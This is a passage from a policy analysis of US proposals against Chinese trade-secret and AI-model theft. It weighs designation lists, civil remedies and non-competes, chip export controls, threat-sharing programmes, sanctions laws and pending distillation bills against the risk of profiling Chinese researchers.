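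Lyons's example is Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist who received a monthly salary from a Chinese university. Under this law, taking the salary would itself be an offence if the university was on the list. An employer could also dismiss someone for taking such money without proving theft. A researcher under pressure from the Chinese government could report it and receive protection instead of prosecution.

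Under the China Initiative, Hu and Chen faced prison over forms whose requirements were in dispute. The proposal has one clear advantage, which is that researchers would know in advance from a public list which money to refuse. David Zheng might have turned down his trip to Nanjing if his hosts had been on such a list. MI5's public alert about the China General Technology Research Institute already works partly this way.

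### Where the list could go wrong

Officials make mistakes about companies. The venture firm IDG Capital spent 11 months on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies before the Pentagon removed it. If it had carried Lyons's designation then, any founder who knowingly accepted the firm's next payment could have gone to prison.

Lyons regards the Xiaomi case as proof that American designations are too easy to overturn. The Pentagon had listed the phone maker largely because of its investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received for serving the state. In 2021 a federal judge found this evidence insufficient. The case can equally support Lyons's critics, since a court that can see the evidence is the main protection against mistaken listings.

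Terrorism law gives a defendant much less protection. A listed group can ask an appeals court to review its designation, but the government may rely on secret evidence. A person on trial for supporting the group cannot argue that the listing was wrong. Lyons does not say whether he would copy these rules. Under such rules, an engineer could go to prison because of an intelligence assessment that neither the engineer nor the jury had seen.

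Lyons's wording also leaves open what a defendant must know. Under the terrorism statute, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew of the group's designation or its terrorism. Lyons requires that the person "knowingly accepted" a benefit from a designated organisation, which could mean only that they knew who was paying. Unless the law clearly requires knowledge of the designation, it would punish some of the unwitting recruits he calls the system's first victims.

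The proposal does not mention ancestry, and Lyons stresses that it covers payments, not association or speech. But most people with a salary, grant or scholarship from a Chinese institution have personal ties to China, and a university linked to the military may employ thousands of people who teach chemistry or English. Whether the law led to profiling would therefore depend on which institutions the government listed and which recipients it chose to charge. The law would be much safer if it listed narrow programmes instead of whole universities, gave people time to end existing contracts and let defendants challenge the evidence.

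Even a careful list would work less reliably against the MSS than against amateurs, because the MSS can rename a front organisation faster than officials in Washington can designate it.

### Cohen's civil remedies and technology assessment

Mark Cohen would move the effort away from criminal law. He told the senators that China handles about 500,000 civil intellectual property cases a year and about 19,000 criminal ones, while American federal prosecutors bring fewer than 50 criminal cases. Cohen thinks Washington strengthens the Chinese state when it presses Beijing for more criminal enforcement, and does little for the victim, who usually wants an injunction or compensation. He points to the American drug company Eli Lilly, which won a trade-secret injunction from a Shanghai court in 2013.

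Dick Durbin gave the same hearing a less encouraging example, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published with his opening statement. The chemicals company INEOS sued the Chinese refiner Sinopec in China for stealing trade secrets. The two companies settled and agreed to make the chemical in dispute together. According to Durbin, engineers then left the joint venture and set up a competitor using INEOS's technology.

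Outsiders cannot tell which outcome is more typical. Cohen reports that China's highest court published only 31 of its 4,213 intellectual property cases in 2024, so he wants Washington to make more transparency its first demand in trade talks on the subject.

His most practical idea for AI companies concerns non-compete agreements, which bar an employee from joining a competitor for a time. To enforce one, a company only has to show where the employee went, whereas a trade-secret case requires it to prove what the employee took and may force it to reveal more of the secret in court. Chinese courts also enforce non-competes, but California, where many leading AI companies are based, largely forbids them.

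Cohen suggests that states should stay free to ban non-competes for moves within the United States but allow them for moves abroad. This could help protect algorithmic secrets, whose theft is hardest to prove. Such a non-compete might have covered Xiaolang Zhang, who was leaving Apple for XPeng in China, but not his former colleague Weibao Wang, who accepted a job at a Chinese company's American subsidiary. The restriction would also fall hardest on foreign researchers who want to go home, most of whom have stolen nothing.

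Cohen also wants Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, its former advisory body on science, and to have the patent office's thousands of scientists and engineers look for emerging threats in patent filings. Better analysis might have prevented some of the confusion over the cost of theft, and it could help officials decide which technologies most need protection, though neither measure would catch thieves.

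### Toner's chip controls and shared warnings

Helen Toner told Durbin that access to chips and computing power is the best lever in the AI competition with China. Durbin had asked about President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. Cohen told Durbin that selling the chips sounded "highly problematic" but that refusing to sell them might be more so, the Senate Judiciary Committee reported.

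Chip controls make a stolen model or training method less useful, because the thief still needs computing power. They do not prevent theft, so they cannot replace better security.

Toner wants the government to warn AI companies about the hackers it is tracking, and she wants the companies to report the misuse they detect. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already run small voluntary programmes for this. She would expand them and speed up security clearances for employees who need to see the warnings. The antitrust guidance she wants would cover cooperation against other security threats as well as distillation.

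These measures have a large advantage over Lyons's rewards, insurance and designations because they do not depend on proving who the attacker works for. A warning about a malicious file helps whether the sender is an MSS contractor or a criminal. Startups would benefit only if the programmes included them, and Toner's recommendations are mainly about frontier companies.

She warns against laws aimed only at distillation because they could make American models harder to sell, or take investigators away from more serious work such as detecting Chinese hackers who use AI.

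### Sanctions law and the pending bills

Lyons told the senators that companies and investors who profit from stolen technology face no consequences, but this was already out of date. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which President Biden signed in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. It also applies to those who give significant support to such a theft.

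The president must choose at least five penalties for each company from a list that includes freezing its property, refusing visas to its executives and restricting its access to American technology. Nobody used the law for three years. The first sanctions, on 24 February 2026, targeted a Russian broker of hacking tools, its owner and a related company in the United Arab Emirates, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The October sanctions on Ding's company and MiraclePlus were also imposed under this Act, as 聯合新聞網's *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施* reports.

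The Act carries some of the same risks as Lyons's list. Mondaq's *Open Questions Add Uncertainty To Scope And Impact* points out that it does not define a "significant" theft and that it allows sanctions on a company's chief executive and directors whether or not they knew about the theft. According to Mondaq's *Potential Sanctions For Alleged Intellectual Property Theft On The Horizon?*, the president must send Congress a report describing the theft, but the law does not explicitly require evidence. The Act also gives no power to ban imports, a gap Lyons would fill by letting the Commerce Department exclude any product made with stolen American technology.

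Two further sanctions bills and a bill on technical guidance were pending in late 2026:

| Measure | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Prevention Act (H.R. 1486) | Let the president freeze property and refuse visas over espionage by companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Maduro's Venezuela | Passed the House in May 2025; still in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 2026 |
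| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and consider sanctions on them | Through the House Foreign Affairs Committee by July 2026; not law |
| Distillation guidance bill | Have the government's standards institute, NIST, develop guidance on distillation attacks | Made public in October 2026 |

The Economic Espionage Prevention Act overlaps heavily with the 2023 law. According to a summary quoted by WorldECR (2025), the bill covers "proprietary information" as well as trade secrets, so it could apply to material that its owner never protected well enough to qualify as a trade secret. The bill passed the House by voice vote and has been with the Senate committee since (PolicySoup, *Economic Espionage Prevention Act*).

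The AI model bill is a response to distillation. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that offenders could be placed on the Commerce Department's Entity List or face emergency economic sanctions. Hansen (2026), one of the bill's supporters, argued in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that passing it would give American companies more time to develop their models safely.

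Critics of the bill object that it relies too much on violations of a company's terms of service, a private contract that the company can rewrite at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that they want it to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. They also worry that the public list of offenders would rest on AI companies' accusations, without independent checks. Both objections are sound. An American AI developer has a commercial interest in seeing a cheaper competitor sanctioned. Publishing a short summary of the evidence in each case would be a modest safeguard.

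The guidance bill would also bring the industry together to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*), which makes it the closest to what Toner recommends. All of these bills lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The party-state and the people

Nearly everyone in this debate says the target is the Chinese government, not people of Chinese descent. Durbin told the April hearing that the response too often falls on them. Lyons devoted a section of his testimony to the distinction. When Durbin asked about foreign students, Lyons said a ban was "a bit off the table for now, and it should be", and recalled that the United States had stayed open to immigrants even in the Soviet era.

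At the same hearing, Senator Ashley Moody said the visa system rolled out a red carpet for people who steal secrets. She complained that it admits citizens of countries whose laws "require their citizens to spy on us", according to The Star's *US visa system ‘rolls out red carpet’ for Chinese spies* (2026). By that reasoning, every Chinese student is a suspect, regardless of what they have done.

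Yang sees the same slide in rules for small businesses. In December 2025 the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, decided to let foreigners other than Chinese citizens own up to 5 per cent of a borrower. It soon replaced that rule with one that requires all owners to be US citizens or nationals living in the United States. The newer rule does not single out Chinese citizens, but it bars loans to any startup with a foreign co-founder.

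Of Lyons's proposals, the one for checks on employees is the hardest to reconcile with his own distinction. He wants mandatory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, and federal authority for technology companies to check their staff for foreign influence. A California law requires employers to tell applicants about a background check, get their consent and let them have a copy of the report. Lyons wants Congress to override this law because he thinks a company should not share such an assessment with the candidate.

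A company has good reason not to tell a suspected spy what it knows. But these checks would look for foreign ties, which immigrants are more likely to have, and a candidate who never sees the report cannot correct it. An engineer who shares a name with someone in a talent programme might lose one job offer after another without learning why.

Toner also wants the law to allow intensive vetting, but concentrated on people with access to highly sensitive secrets. She asked for "a scalpel" instead of "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures", and Yang used almost the same words in June. For an AI company, that could mean close checks on the few employees who can copy model weights, whatever their nationality, and ordinary checks on everyone else.

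Yang would also require agencies to tell Congress how many investigations they open, how many they close without charges and how many end in convictions. The Justice Department never published these figures in full for the China Initiative, so journalists and academics had to compile them from press releases and court files.
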